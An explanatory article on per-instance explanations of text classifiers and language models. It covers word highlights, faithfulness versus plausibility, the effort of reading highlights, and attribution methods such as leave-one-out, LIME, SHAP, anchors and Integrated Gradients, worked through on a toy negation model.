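# Explaining a text model's predictions one at a time: word highlights, what they cost their readers, and how to summarise many of them

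## What a per-instance explanation is and who reads it

A per-instance explanation, or local explanation, is an account of why a model gave one particular output for one particular input. In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, the input is a text. The usual explanation is a number for each word, shown as colour on the text, with stronger colour for words that contributed more to the output. Developers use these displays to look for faults in their models. Other people see them alongside a recommendation they have to act on or a decision about themselves.

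A model classifies film reviews from IMDB as positive or negative. It labels one review negative, and the strongest highlights fall on "3", "/" and "10". *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023) shows a case of this kind from a model that gets 93% of reviews right.

If the colours are accurate, a person looking at the display learns that the reviewer's own rating weighed heavily in this prediction, more than anything in the review about acting or plot. This is useful, but the display shows little more. One coloured text can't show whether the model would still have predicted "negative" with the rating cut out, or how it would classify "my brother gave this 3/10 and my brother is an idiot". Ebert and colleagues, who went on to find the rating pattern across many reviews, raise the same doubt about a model that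 judges whether one sentence contradicts another. If the word "not" gets a very high weight in one pair of sentences, a reader can't tell from that pair alone whether the model has learned to predict "contradiction" whenever "not" appears, regardless of the words around it.

### From text to probability

The film-review model is a text classifier. It takes a text and outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of classes, in this case two. Its developers train it on thousands of reviews already marked with the right answer, called the label.

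Before the model can process a review, a program cuts the text into tokens, the units the model works with. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, so "3/10" makes three tokens, and a rare word may break into several. (A display that colours whole words therefore has to merge the scores of their pieces somehow.) From the tokens the model computes one raw score for each class. This raw score, the logit, can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

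$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, and the sum runs over all classes. If the review gets a logit of 2.3 for "negative" and −1.2 for "positive", the probability of "negative" is $e^{2.3}/(e^{2.3}+e^{-1.2})$, or about 0.97.

Raising the logit for "negative" from 2.3 to 5.8 raises the probability only from 0.97 to 0.999. A word can therefore add a lot to the logit and almost nothing to the probability, so anyone scoring words has to choose which of the two to explain.

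Generative language models, the kind behind chatbots, use the same arithmetic with a much longer list of classes. The input is the text so far. The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which contains tens of thousands of tokens or more, and converts the logits into probabilities. The system picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. One answer is therefore a chain of perhaps several hundred predictions, each of which could have its own explanation. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, formally defines a local explanation with the single most probable token as the output. A person who asks "why did it give me this answer?" is usually asking about more than one token.

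### Scores, highlights and other explanations

An attribution score is a number representing how much one part of the input contributed to the output. Researchers also call it salience, relevance or feature importance. Some methods give the score a sign, so that "superb" can count against a prediction that a review is negative, while others give only a size. A highlight displays these scores as colour or marking on the text. Its designer chooses the colour scale, the cut-off below which words stay plain, and whether to show words that counted against the prediction, so the same scores can produce rather different highlights.

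An explanation's faithfulness is easily confused with its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model relied on. Plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In a review with "dreadful" in the middle and "3/10" at the end, a highlight on "dreadful" would satisfy nearly everyone. If the model relied on the rating and ignored "dreadful", that highlight is plausible but unfaithful, which is a problem because readers have no reason to check it. A highlight on the slash in "3/10" looks silly but may be faithful.

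*Mediators* (Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller, 2022), a position paper on explaining language models through conversation, rates written sentences as the most plausible kind of explanation and warns that they can produce unwarranted trust in the model. It also acknowledges that a truly faithful explanation may be impossible. It is therefore safer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

Developers most often hope highlights will help them catch a shortcut, a surface pattern that predicts the label in the data but is the wrong reason for it. The film rating is a slightly odd example, since "3/10" is excellent evidence that the reviewer disliked the film. It counts as a shortcut because the developers wanted a model that can judge what a review says. A model that sees the rating can get the label right without using the rest of the text, and may then do badly on reviews that have no rating.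 *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, a survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), describes a clearer case in 20Newsgroups, a collection of posts often used to train models to sort text by topic. Some punctuation marks appear more often under one topic simply because of how the people who posted there wrote, and models use those marks as clues to the topic even though they have nothing to do with what a post is about.

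The discussion below is mainly about word scores, but there are other ways to explain a single prediction. Feldhus and colleagues compare several using a line from a review, "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy", which a model classes as positive. Word scores would pick out "best" and "unpredictable". Another kind of explanation is a list of the training examples that most influenced the prediction, such as another positive line about a "delightfully unpredictable" comedy. A third is a small edit that flips the prediction. Changing "best" to "worst" and "unpredictable" to "predictable" should flip it, but if changing "best" to "finest" also does, something is wrong with the model.

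A model can also write out a reason for its prediction, such as "Unpredictable comedies are funny." Generative models do this readily, but Atakishiyev and colleagues explain that the written reason may not describe how the model reached its answer. For example, a model may write that ten apples minus three plus five makes twelve. It may have done the subtraction and addition, or it may have matched the question to a pattern in its training data and produced the steps as likely-looking text. The written steps are the same in both cases.

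All of these concern one input. A global explanation describes how a model behaves over many inputs, though Atakishiyev and colleagues tie the term more closely to a model's internal machinery. In a survey, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni compare 15 studies in which people use explanations to find and fix a model's faults. Thirteen of the studies use explanations of single predictions, and ten of those use nothing else. They suggest this is because a global explanation of a complex model can hardly show the details in a form people can follow, so the less obvious faults stay hidden. An explanation can also fall between the two and cover a group of predictions, such as all the harmless comments that a model wrongly flagged.

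### Who reads them

In most of this research, the intended reader of an explanation is a developer. Developers want to know how the model will handle new texts, and a single explanation gives them a clue. They cannot always judge that clue alone. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni give the example of a model that classifies medical records. Machine-learning engineers rarely know enough medicine to tell whether a highlighted term is a sensible reason for a diagnosis code or just reflects how the hospital fills in its paperwork, so they bring in doctors.

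A person who decides cases with the model's help, by contrast, needs to know quickly whether to go along with the model on the case in front of them. For example, a website moderator may have to keep or delete a comment that a classifier has flagged as toxic, with a queue of others waiting. Ebert and colleagues cite a sentence to which such a model gives a toxicity probability of 0.85: "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people." If the strongest colour is on "gay", the moderator has good grounds to overrule the model. Whether the model makes this mistake in general matters to them mainly as a hint about when to be suspicious.

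Another reader is the person the decision affects. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on a judgment, describes a case in which an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand the decision and challenge it. The case did not involve a text model, but her position would have been the same if it had. Such a reader sees one explanation, probably once, and has no training in reading it. EU law now has a second right of this kind in Article 86 of the AI Act. The consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. Article 86 became applicable with most of the Act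 on 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify the systems it covers start only on 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). It is unclear how much use anyone can make of the right before then.

A per-instance explanation meets only some of the needs of the person affected by a decision, even though they care about exactly one case. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, includes detecting errors and discrimination among the things people should be able to do with an explanation. A rejected applicant can see an error in their own file, but to show discrimination they usually have to know how the system treated other people who differed from them in sex or age and in little else. An explanation of their own case does not contain that information.

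### The effort of reading one

Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands of a person, whose attention and working memory are limited. Researchers often measure it by questionnaire. When a text has highlights, part of the load comes from the text itself. A page of a rental contract takes more effort to read than a forty-word complaint about a toaster, with or without highlights. The rest comes from the explanation, because the reader has to learn what the colours stand for, compare shades, keep the model's answer in mind, and work out why a punctuation mark such as a slash is dark red.

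Adding to one part can reduce the other. A highlight on "3/10" may reduce the total effort by sparing someone the rest of the review. But that reader will then miss whatever else the review contained, including any sentence that shows the model is wrong. Experiments are needed to find out whether highlights save effort and what readers miss as a result.

Feldhus and colleagues point out that when people explain an event, they pick a few causes out of a much longer chain, because the whole chain would overload the listener. An explanation should therefore be concise. It should also be sufficient, meaning that it holds enough information to justify the prediction. For the review with "3/10", three tokens easily meet both demands. For a long, lukewarm review in which forty mild words each shift the prediction slightly, no short explanation is sufficient, and a display that colours only the top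 five words makes the prediction look simpler than it is. Feldhus and colleagues propose giving explanations in small portions within a conversation and letting the reader ask for more. This spreads the effort over several turns but requires the reader to know what to ask.

Readers learn a colour scale once, but practice hardly helps them with the texts. Each explanation comes with a new text, which they must understand before they can say whether its highlighted words are good reasons. The IMDB test set, which Ebert and colleagues sampled, holds 25,000 reviews. At one minute per review, a developer would need more than 400 hours, or about ten working weeks, to go through the highlights for one version of one model. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni count the effort of inspecting every example among the main limitations of explaining predictions one at a time.

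In practice, the developer looks at a few dozen explanations. But they want to know whether the model relies on ratings in general, across all 25,000 reviews and any written later. Ebert and colleagues warn that if those few dozen are untypical, the developer may come away with a general rule that is false.

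## Scoring words by removing them from the text

The most direct way to score a word is to remove it from the text, run the model again and see how much the output changes. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) proposed this for models of language and applied it to words, phrases and parts of the network. If the model does worse without a word, the word was helping. Sometimes removing a word improves the model's prediction, which makes that word a clue to why the model made a mistake.

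These methods need only the model's outputs, so they work on any classifier and, with some adaptation, on a chatbot that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface. They differ in which words they remove together and in how they turn the results into scores. The user must first choose which output to explain, which pieces of text to remove, and what to put in their place. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the mathematics behind word scores in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They conclude that no method is free of such assumptions, and they want researchers to report them along with the highlight.

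### Output, unit and baseline

For a classifier, the output to explain is usually the logit or the probability of the predicted class. A single logit can mislead, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If a word raises the logits for "negative" and "positive" by one each, it gets a score of +1 for "negative", but the probability doesn't change. Scoring the difference between two logits avoids this. It also makes the explanation more specific, because a word's score then depends on which alternative the class is compared with. In a post that a model classifies as hockey, the word "season" may be strong evidence against medicine but no evidence against baseball.

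The unit removed can be a token, a word, a sentence or a passage. Single tokens give the finest scores, but they can split a word's score among its pieces. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, found high scores in several models for the word "Sentence", which labelled part of a prompt. The scores were lower in GPT-Neo, an older model whose tokenizer cuts that word in two. Removing whole sentences or passages takes fewer runs and gives the reader fewer scores to read, but a score for a sentence doesn't show which words in it mattered.

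Removing a word also requires a baseline, which is whatever stands in for the absent word. The simplest option is to delete the word and put nothing in its place. Deleting "not" from "not good" leaves a normal phrase, but deleting "film" from "the film bored me" leaves "the bored me", and the broken grammar may cause part of the change in output. Deletion also shifts the position of every later token and can change how the tokenizer splits the text. For this reason, *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the tokens in place in its removal tests and blocks the connections through which the model reads them.

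Another option is to replace the word with a mask, a special token that marks a blank. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) masks "green" in "He is a green hand" and argues that this removes the word's meaning without giving the model unusual input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that a mask stands for "no information here" only in a model that learned to fill in masks during training. Models that learned only to predict the next token, including most chatbots, have no token or value with that meaning. The objection seems right, so a mask is a sound baseline for classifiers built on BERT, a widely used text model that learned by filling in blanks, but a doubtful one for most generative models.

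Replacing a word with likely substitutes keeps the text fluent. A language model proposes words that fit the gap, and the score compares the prediction for the real word with a weighted average of the predictions for the substitutes. The score therefore measures what a word adds to what the rest of the text already implies, which most people looking at a highlight would not expect. In "a dreadful, boring mess", the likely substitutes for "dreadful" include "terrible" and "awful", so the prediction hardly changes and "dreadful" scores close to zero. Shilpika and colleagues use substitutes, and in their experiments most tokens that scored near zero were easy to guess from the surrounding text.

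### When the output is a whole reply

For a classifier, a text of $n$ tokens gets $n$ scores. A generative model makes one prediction per reply token, so a prompt of $n$ tokens and a reply of $m$ tokens get $n \times m$ scores. With 300 tokens in the prompt and 200 in the reply, that is 60,000 scores. Each reply token also depends on the reply tokens before it, and counting those as inputs adds another 19,900.

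With removal methods, most of this burden falls on the reader, because nobody can read 60,000 scores but a program can compute them in 301 runs. The program removes a prompt token, feeds the model the altered prompt followed by the original reply, and records the probability of each reply token. Each run gives all 200 numbers. Some methods that use the model's internals can't handle all the reply tokens at once in this way, and the computation required by the one in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) grows roughly in proportion to the number of output tokens.

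One remedy is to treat the reply, or a chosen part of it, as a single output. Its score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$F(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is token number $t$ of the reply, and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the reply before it. Each prompt token now gets one score, the change in $F$ when that token is removed. Effects can cancel, so a prompt word that makes the first half of a reply more likely and the second half less likely may score near zero.

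*DeltaTrace* (2026) covers models that write out their reasoning before answering, and allows either the final answer or the full response as the target. If the target is only the answer, the model's reasoning stays in its input when a fact is removed from the prompt. If that reasoning already states the answer, the answer will stay likely and the missing fact will look unimportant.

Shilpika and colleagues score whole replies with likely substitutes as the baseline. For the prompt token in position $i$ of prompt $p$, and a reply $r$, their score is

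$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{w} P(w \mid p_{-i})\; P(r \mid p_{i \to w})}$$

The sum runs over every token $w$ in the vocabulary. $P(w \mid p_{-i})$ is the probability of $w$ in position $i$ given the rest of the prompt, and $p_{i \to w}$ is the prompt with $w$ in that position. A positive score means the real token made the reply more likely than the substitutes did on average, while a negative score means some other token would have made the reply more likely.

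The researchers found an example of a negative score in a small Llama model. The prompt began with "Passage:", gave a few lines about the Cassini space probe and asked when it was launched. The model gave a muddled reply that began "1997?". The piece "age" in "Passage" had a negative score, and the model gave a higher probability to "entence" in its place. Changing "Passage" to "Sentence" produced a coherent answer, "The answer is 1997." Even the nonsense word "Passentence" worked. The score had therefore identified a fault that a person could confirm by editing the prompt.

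But this method requires a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt requires a million altered prompts. The researchers used a supercomputer to test seven prompts on models with under two billion parameters. They suggest limiting the sum to the most likely substitutes.

Other methods reduce the number of inputs by scoring sentences. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, argue that a sentence expresses a complete thought, while a token alone is ambiguous. With their method, a reader picks a sentence in the reply and sees which sentences of the prompt influenced it. A fifteen-sentence prompt gives fifteen scores per chosen sentence, few enough for a person to take in.

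### Leave-one-out

A toy model small enough to calculate by hand shows how the main methods differ. It scores the positivity of a text from two words:

$$v = -0.5\cdot\text{not} + 2\cdot\text{good} - 3\cdot\text{not}\cdot\text{good}$$

Each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The empty text scores 0, "not" alone scores −0.5, and "good" alone scores 2. "Not good" scores −0.5 + 2 − 3 = −1.5. The −3 is an interaction, a term that applies only when both words are present, and it is how this model correctly handles negation.

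Leave-one-out removes each word in turn and keeps the rest:

$$s_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

$N$ is the full set of words, and $N \setminus \{i\}$ is the set without word $i$. Removing "not" raises the score from −1.5 to 2, so "not" gets −1.5 − 2 = −3.5. Removing "good" raises it from −1.5 to −0.5, so "good" gets −1.0. Highlighting the words by these scores would colour "good" as a negative word.

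The method takes $n + 1$ runs of the model, one for the full text and one for each word. It involves no random sampling, and anyone can check a score by deleting the word and running the model again. But the scores don't add up to anything in particular. Here they sum to −4.5, three times the output they are supposed to explain.

Redundancy is a worse problem. If a reviewer writes "3/10" in the first line and again in the last, removing either rating leaves the other, so the prediction barely changes and both score about zero. The same happens with passages. *Cited but Unused* (2026) examines systems that answer questions from documents supplied with the prompt, and uses attribution to tell whether a claim in the answer came from the documents or from the model's memory. Leave-one-out reached an AUROC of only 0.541 to 0.667 across six models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.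 According to the paper, a model can often produce the same fact from another passage or from memory, so the drop is small whichever source it used.

### LIME

LIME removes many words at a time, at random, and looks for a simple rule that fits the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it; the name stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The program makes several thousand altered copies of the text, each missing a random selection of words, and runs the model on every copy. It gives each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original. Finally it fits a linear model $g$, in which every word simply adds or subtracts a fixed amount, by making this weighted error as small as possible:

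$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $f(z)$ is the real model's output for the altered copy $z$, and $D(x,z)$ is the copy's distance from the original text $x$. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use cosine distance, which grows as a copy loses more words. The width $\sigma$ sets how fast a copy's weight falls with distance. They also limit the explanation to $K$ words. The Lasso procedure picks the $K$ most useful words, and an ordinary least-squares fit then gives each one its score.

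"Not good" has only four versions, so no sampling is necessary. With equal weights, the best linear fit has an intercept of 0.75 and coefficients of −2.0 for "not" and +0.5 for "good". With a width of 0.5 and the empty text counted as distance 1, LIME gives the full text a weight of 1, each single word 0.71, and the empty text only 0.02. These weights change the coefficients to −3.4 for "not" and −0.9 for "good", close to the leave-one-out scores.

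| Version | Toy model | Fit with equal weights | Fit with LIME's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0.75 | 2.80 |
| not | −0.5 | −1.25 | −0.57 |
| good | 2 | 1.25 | 1.93 |
| not good | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1.45 |

Neither line fits everywhere. The line fitted with equal weights predicts −0.75 for "not good", half the true value of −1.5. The line fitted with LIME's weights is nearly right for the real text and its close neighbours, but far off for the empty text. Narrowing or widening the neighbourhood can flip the sign of the score for "good". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the text. They suggest measuring how well the line fits and showing users the result.

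LIME has the advantages of needing no access to the model's internals and keeping its explanations short. It can also reveal a model's faults. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The words with high scores included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. Their version for text also removes every occurrence of a word at once, so identical copies can't hide each other's effect as they do in leave-one-out, although a paraphrase still can.

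Because the sampling is random, two runs on the same text may give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the weighting a fair protection against sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found several sources of uncertainty in LIME and warns against overlooking them. More samples help, and they take little time if the model is fast. In 2016, 5,000 samples from a classifier made of a thousand decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. A large language model is vastly bigger and would also have to run 5,000 times, and a user of a commercial chatbot pays for each run.

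ContextCite, a relative of LIME for generated text, uses far fewer altered copies. It removes random sets of source sentences and fits a sparse linear model to the probability of the reply. But *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces the sources of a reply through long conversations, points out that half of the conversations in one of its collections have 77 sentences or more, so 64 altered copies leave more unknowns than observations. Many sets of scores then fit equally well, and the preference for few non-zero scores picks one. Random removal also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy when the model can answer from memory as well as from the text. In *Cited but Unused*, ContextCite with 64 copies reached an AUROC of 0.507, no better than guessing.

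If the chatbot returns only text, LIME has no probabilities to fit. Rezaee and colleagues adapted LIME by having the chatbot write a new reply to each altered prompt and measuring how much of the original reply was lost. This took 1,000 calls per prompt. Their own method makes 20,000 calls once, to collect training material. It trains one network to tell real pairs of prompt and reply from mismatched ones, then uses that network to train a second one to pick out the influential sentences. After that, explanations need no further calls, so the method uses fewer calls in total than LIME after 20 prompts.

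On Rezaee and colleagues' main test of whether the chosen sentences carry the output, the method did slightly worse than LIME, at 0.108 against 0.131 for a Llama model. The more serious worry is that the networks learn which kinds of prompt sentence usually go with which kinds of reply, which may differ from what the chatbot relied on for a particular reply. Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational, not causal. In one of their examples, about why people say "half a dozen", the method assigned 0.82 of the influence to "Explain like I'm five". GPT-4o, prompted to judge the same case, assigned none to that instruction and 0.70 to the question itself.

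### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are words and the winnings are the model's output. If the text is built up from nothing, one word at a time, each word changes the output by an amount that depends on which words are already there. A word's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders of adding the words.

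With two words there are two orders. If "not" arrives first, it changes the score by −0.5, and "good" then changes it by −1.0. If "good" arrives first, it adds 2, and "not" then changes the score by −3.5. The average for "not" is −2.0, and for "good" it is +0.5. For any number of words $n$, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

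$S$ is a set of words already present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought Shapley values together with LIME and several other methods under the name SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations). They proved that among methods that explain an output by adding up a fixed score for each word, only Shapley values have three desirable properties. The scores plus a starting value equal the model's output, so −2.0 + 0.5 gives the toy model's −1.5. A word that isn't in the text gets zero. If the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score doesn't fall.

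Shapley values also handle redundancy better than leave-one-out does. Suppose a text contains "3/10" twice, and one occurrence raises the logit for "negative" by 4 but the second adds nothing further. Leave-one-out gives each occurrence 0, while Shapley gives each 2.

The proof requires a definition of the model's output when words are missing. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's average output over all texts that contain the remaining words. Since that average is very hard to compute, they often approximate it by assuming that words occur independently. Sarpong and Commey show that the approximation matches the average only if words are independent, and in ordinary language they never are. Two programs can report different "SHAP values" for the same review because they fill in missing words differently.

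Calculating exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of the words. Twenty words have about a million subsets, and each extra word doubles the number. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) calls this infeasible for models with many inputs, so in practice people estimate the values. The simplest method draws random orders of the words and averages each word's effect across them. Each order takes about $n$ runs for a text of $n$ words, so 100 orders of a 20-word text take about 2,000 runs.

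Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's own estimate, uses the same kind of linear fit as LIME but with a different weight for each altered copy:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

$|z|$ is the number of words left in the copy. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty text, which forces the fit to match the model's output on both. For a 20-word text, a copy with one word missing, or with only one word left, has nearly 50,000 times the weight of a copy with ten words, but LIME gives hardly any weight to copies that have lost almost all their words. In the toy model, these weights give scores of −2.0 and +0.5 with an intercept of 0. The fit is exact for "not good" but off by 1.5 for each word alone. The fit with equal weights produced the same two scores only because the text has two words. With three or more, the two fits generally differ.

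*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the two estimation methods on decision trees, one of which had ten inputs. With the same number of runs, regression came much closer to the true values than sampling orders did, but it is still slow for large models. Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025), in *PLEX*, therefore trained a small network to imitate LIME's or SHAP's scores from the numbers inside a classifier. They report more than 92% agreement with the original scores in about a hundredth of the time. However, the network can't be expected to correct errors in the scores it learned from.

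### Why "good" changes sign

The methods give "good" different scores only because of the interaction term. Without it, every method would score "not" at −0.5 and "good" at +2. Leave-one-out adds the full −3 to both words' scores, because removing either word removes the whole interaction. This gives −3.5 and −1.0, and the total is too negative by 3 because the interaction is counted twice. Shapley splits the −3 equally, adding −1.5 to each score, which gives −2.0 and +0.5.

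Both sets of scores are correct, but they measure different things. The −1.0 for "good" measures the effect of removing that word and keeping everything else, which makes the text less negative. The +0.5 is the word's share when the final −1.5 is divided fairly between the two words, and it reflects that "good" is a positive word when "not" is absent. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two such explanations is correct until someone has said which properties the scores should have.

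Some methods combine two scores for each piece of text. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), which explains why an AI agent took a particular step, adds how much less likely the action becomes without a sentence to how well that sentence supports the action on its own. For a text with two parts, a part's Shapley value averages two similar quantities, the effect of adding that part when the other is present and the effect of adding it when the other is absent.

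Still, no method that gives one number per word can show what the toy model does, because the important one of its three terms belongs to the pair "not good" rather than to either word. A developer who saw "good" in the negative colour might wrongly suspect that the model had mislearned the word, while one who saw it in the positive colour might wrongly suspect that the model had missed the negation. Scoring "not good" as a single phrase would show the pair's effect, but someone would have to know in advance which words belong together.

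### Anchors

An anchor is a set of words in a text. As long as those words stay, the model will almost always predict the same class, even if the rest of the text changes. Unlike methods that divide the model's output among the words, an anchor gives an if-then rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced anchors in *Nothing Else Matters* because a LIME explanation doesn't show which other texts it applies to. An anchor applies to any text that meets the rule's condition.

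The central quantity is precision, the probability that the prediction survives when everything outside the anchor changes at random:

$$\text{Precision}(c) = P\big(f(z) = f(x) \,\big|\, z \text{ contains the words in } c\big)$$

Here $f$ gives the predicted class, $x$ is the original text, $z$ is a randomly altered copy and $c$ is the candidate anchor. Ribeiro and colleagues look for the shortest $c$ with a precision of at least 0.95. *MAnchors* (2025) gives a later form, which selects the rule with the widest coverage (the one that applies to the most inputs) from those that reach the threshold with high probability.

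We count a text as negative if the toy model scores it below zero. If "not" stays, the text is negative whether "good" is there (−1.5) or not (−0.5), so "not" has a precision of 1 and is an anchor. If "good" stays and "not" is absent half the time, the prediction is negative only half the time. The explanation of "not good" is therefore "not", which doesn't show whether "good" raises or lowers the score.

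The method builds an anchor greedily, adding at each step the word that raises precision most. It estimates precision by running the model on sampled copies of the text. By a standard statistical bound, about 740 samples are enough to estimate one candidate's precision to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. To save runs, the search stops sampling once one candidate is clearly ahead, so the total number of runs depends on the text. In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) ran the public version on 10,000 documents, which took almost two days, or about 17 seconds per document. They cut the total time to just over an hour by improving the code.

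The baseline matters here too. In the version that Mor and colleagues describe, a language model fills each gap with one of its 500 most likely words. An anchor's 95% is therefore 95% of the texts that model would write, which may differ from real ones.

Where a short anchor exists, it is easy to read and can expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a model that answers questions about pictures. When asked what the mustache in one photo was made of, it answered "banana". The anchor was the single word "What". With the picture held fixed, the model answered "banana" to about 95% of questions containing that word, including "What is the ground made of?" A LIME explanation with a high score on "What" would have hinted at the fault but not shown how far it extended. In simulations on two sets of tabular data, anchors were also more precise than LIME at every level of coverage. Ribeiro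 and colleagues note that the models in these simulations behaved simply over most of their inputs, which favours short rules.

Many texts have no such rule. If the prediction for a lukewarm review depends on dozens of mild words, the search keeps adding words until the anchor covers much of the review, and the resulting rule is so long that it applies to hardly any other text.

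## Scoring words from inside the model

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can score every word in a text without removing any. One run forwards and one run backwards through the model are often enough, whereas LIME or Shapley values may take thousands of runs. Developers have the weights of their own models and can get those of openly published ones such as Llama and Mistral, but users of a commercial chatbot usually don't have access to its weights.

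These methods work on embeddings, the lists of numbers, often several thousand long, that a model uses in place of tokens. A word is either in a text or not, but the numbers in its embedding can change by any small amount, so a program can calculate how fast the model's output changes as they do.

### The gradient

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the embedding. The forward pass computes the output from the text. The backward pass then works back to the embeddings, layer by layer, and computes the slopes for every token at once.

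A highlight needs one number per token, and Grad-L2 uses the gradient's length:

$$s_i = \left\| \nabla_{e_i} f \right\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{ik}}\right)^2}$$

Here $f$ is the output and $e_{ik}$ is number $k$ in the embedding of token $i$.

The toy model can illustrate this if each word's presence can take any value from 0 to 1. The slope for "not" is then −0.5 − 3·good, and the slope for "good" is 2 − 3·not. For the full text "not good", these are −3.5 and −1.0. A length is never negative, so the Grad-L2 scores are 3.5 and 1.0. A reader can see that the output is more sensitive to "not" but can't tell whether each word raises or lowers it.

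The typical failure occurs where the output is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe an output that rises with its input from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the slope is zero, even though removing the input would lower the output from 1 to 0. The same could happen when a classifier reads a review with five damning phrases, any two of which are enough for a negative prediction. Plain gradients also do badly on large models. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, tried them on a Llama model with eight billion weights. The gradients were slightly better than random scores at finding the important tokens in one task and worse than random in two others.

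### Gradient times input

Multiplying each slope by the number it belongs to restores the sign:

$$s_i = \sum_k e_{ik}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{ik}}$$

This estimates how much the output would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant. Both toy words have a presence of 1, so "not" gets −3.5 and "good" gets −1.0, the same scores as with leave-one-out.

Computing the product still takes one forward and one backward pass. But the slope rarely stays the same in a real model, and the product, like the slope, is zero in a flat region.

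### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed averaging the slope over a whole path instead of taking it at one point. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline $x'$, such as a text whose embeddings are all zero, and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the input is the baseline, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the real text. A token's score is the sum of this quantity over the numbers in its embedding. The method has a property called completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs:

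$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

In the flat example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the input of 2 gives the full change of 1.

For "not good", both presences equal $\alpha$ along the path from the empty text:

$$\text{not: } \int_0^1 (-0.5 - 3\alpha)\,d\alpha = -2.0 \qquad \text{good: } \int_0^1 (2 - 3\alpha)\,d\alpha = +0.5$$

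These are the Shapley values, and they add up to the output of −1.5.

Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms to justify their method because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad explanation from a badly behaved model. They proved that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Sarpong and Commey accept that such proofs strengthen the case for the method, but point out that each proof considers only one type of method, chosen in advance.

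A program approximates the integral by computing the gradient at a series of points, usually 20 to 300 according to Sundararajan and colleagues. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, used 16 points on the eight-billion-weight Llama. Each film review took 6.45 seconds, compared with 0.63 seconds for a plain gradient. If the points are too far apart, the program can miss an abrupt change in the output. This error can be detected because the scores will then not add up to the total that completeness requires.

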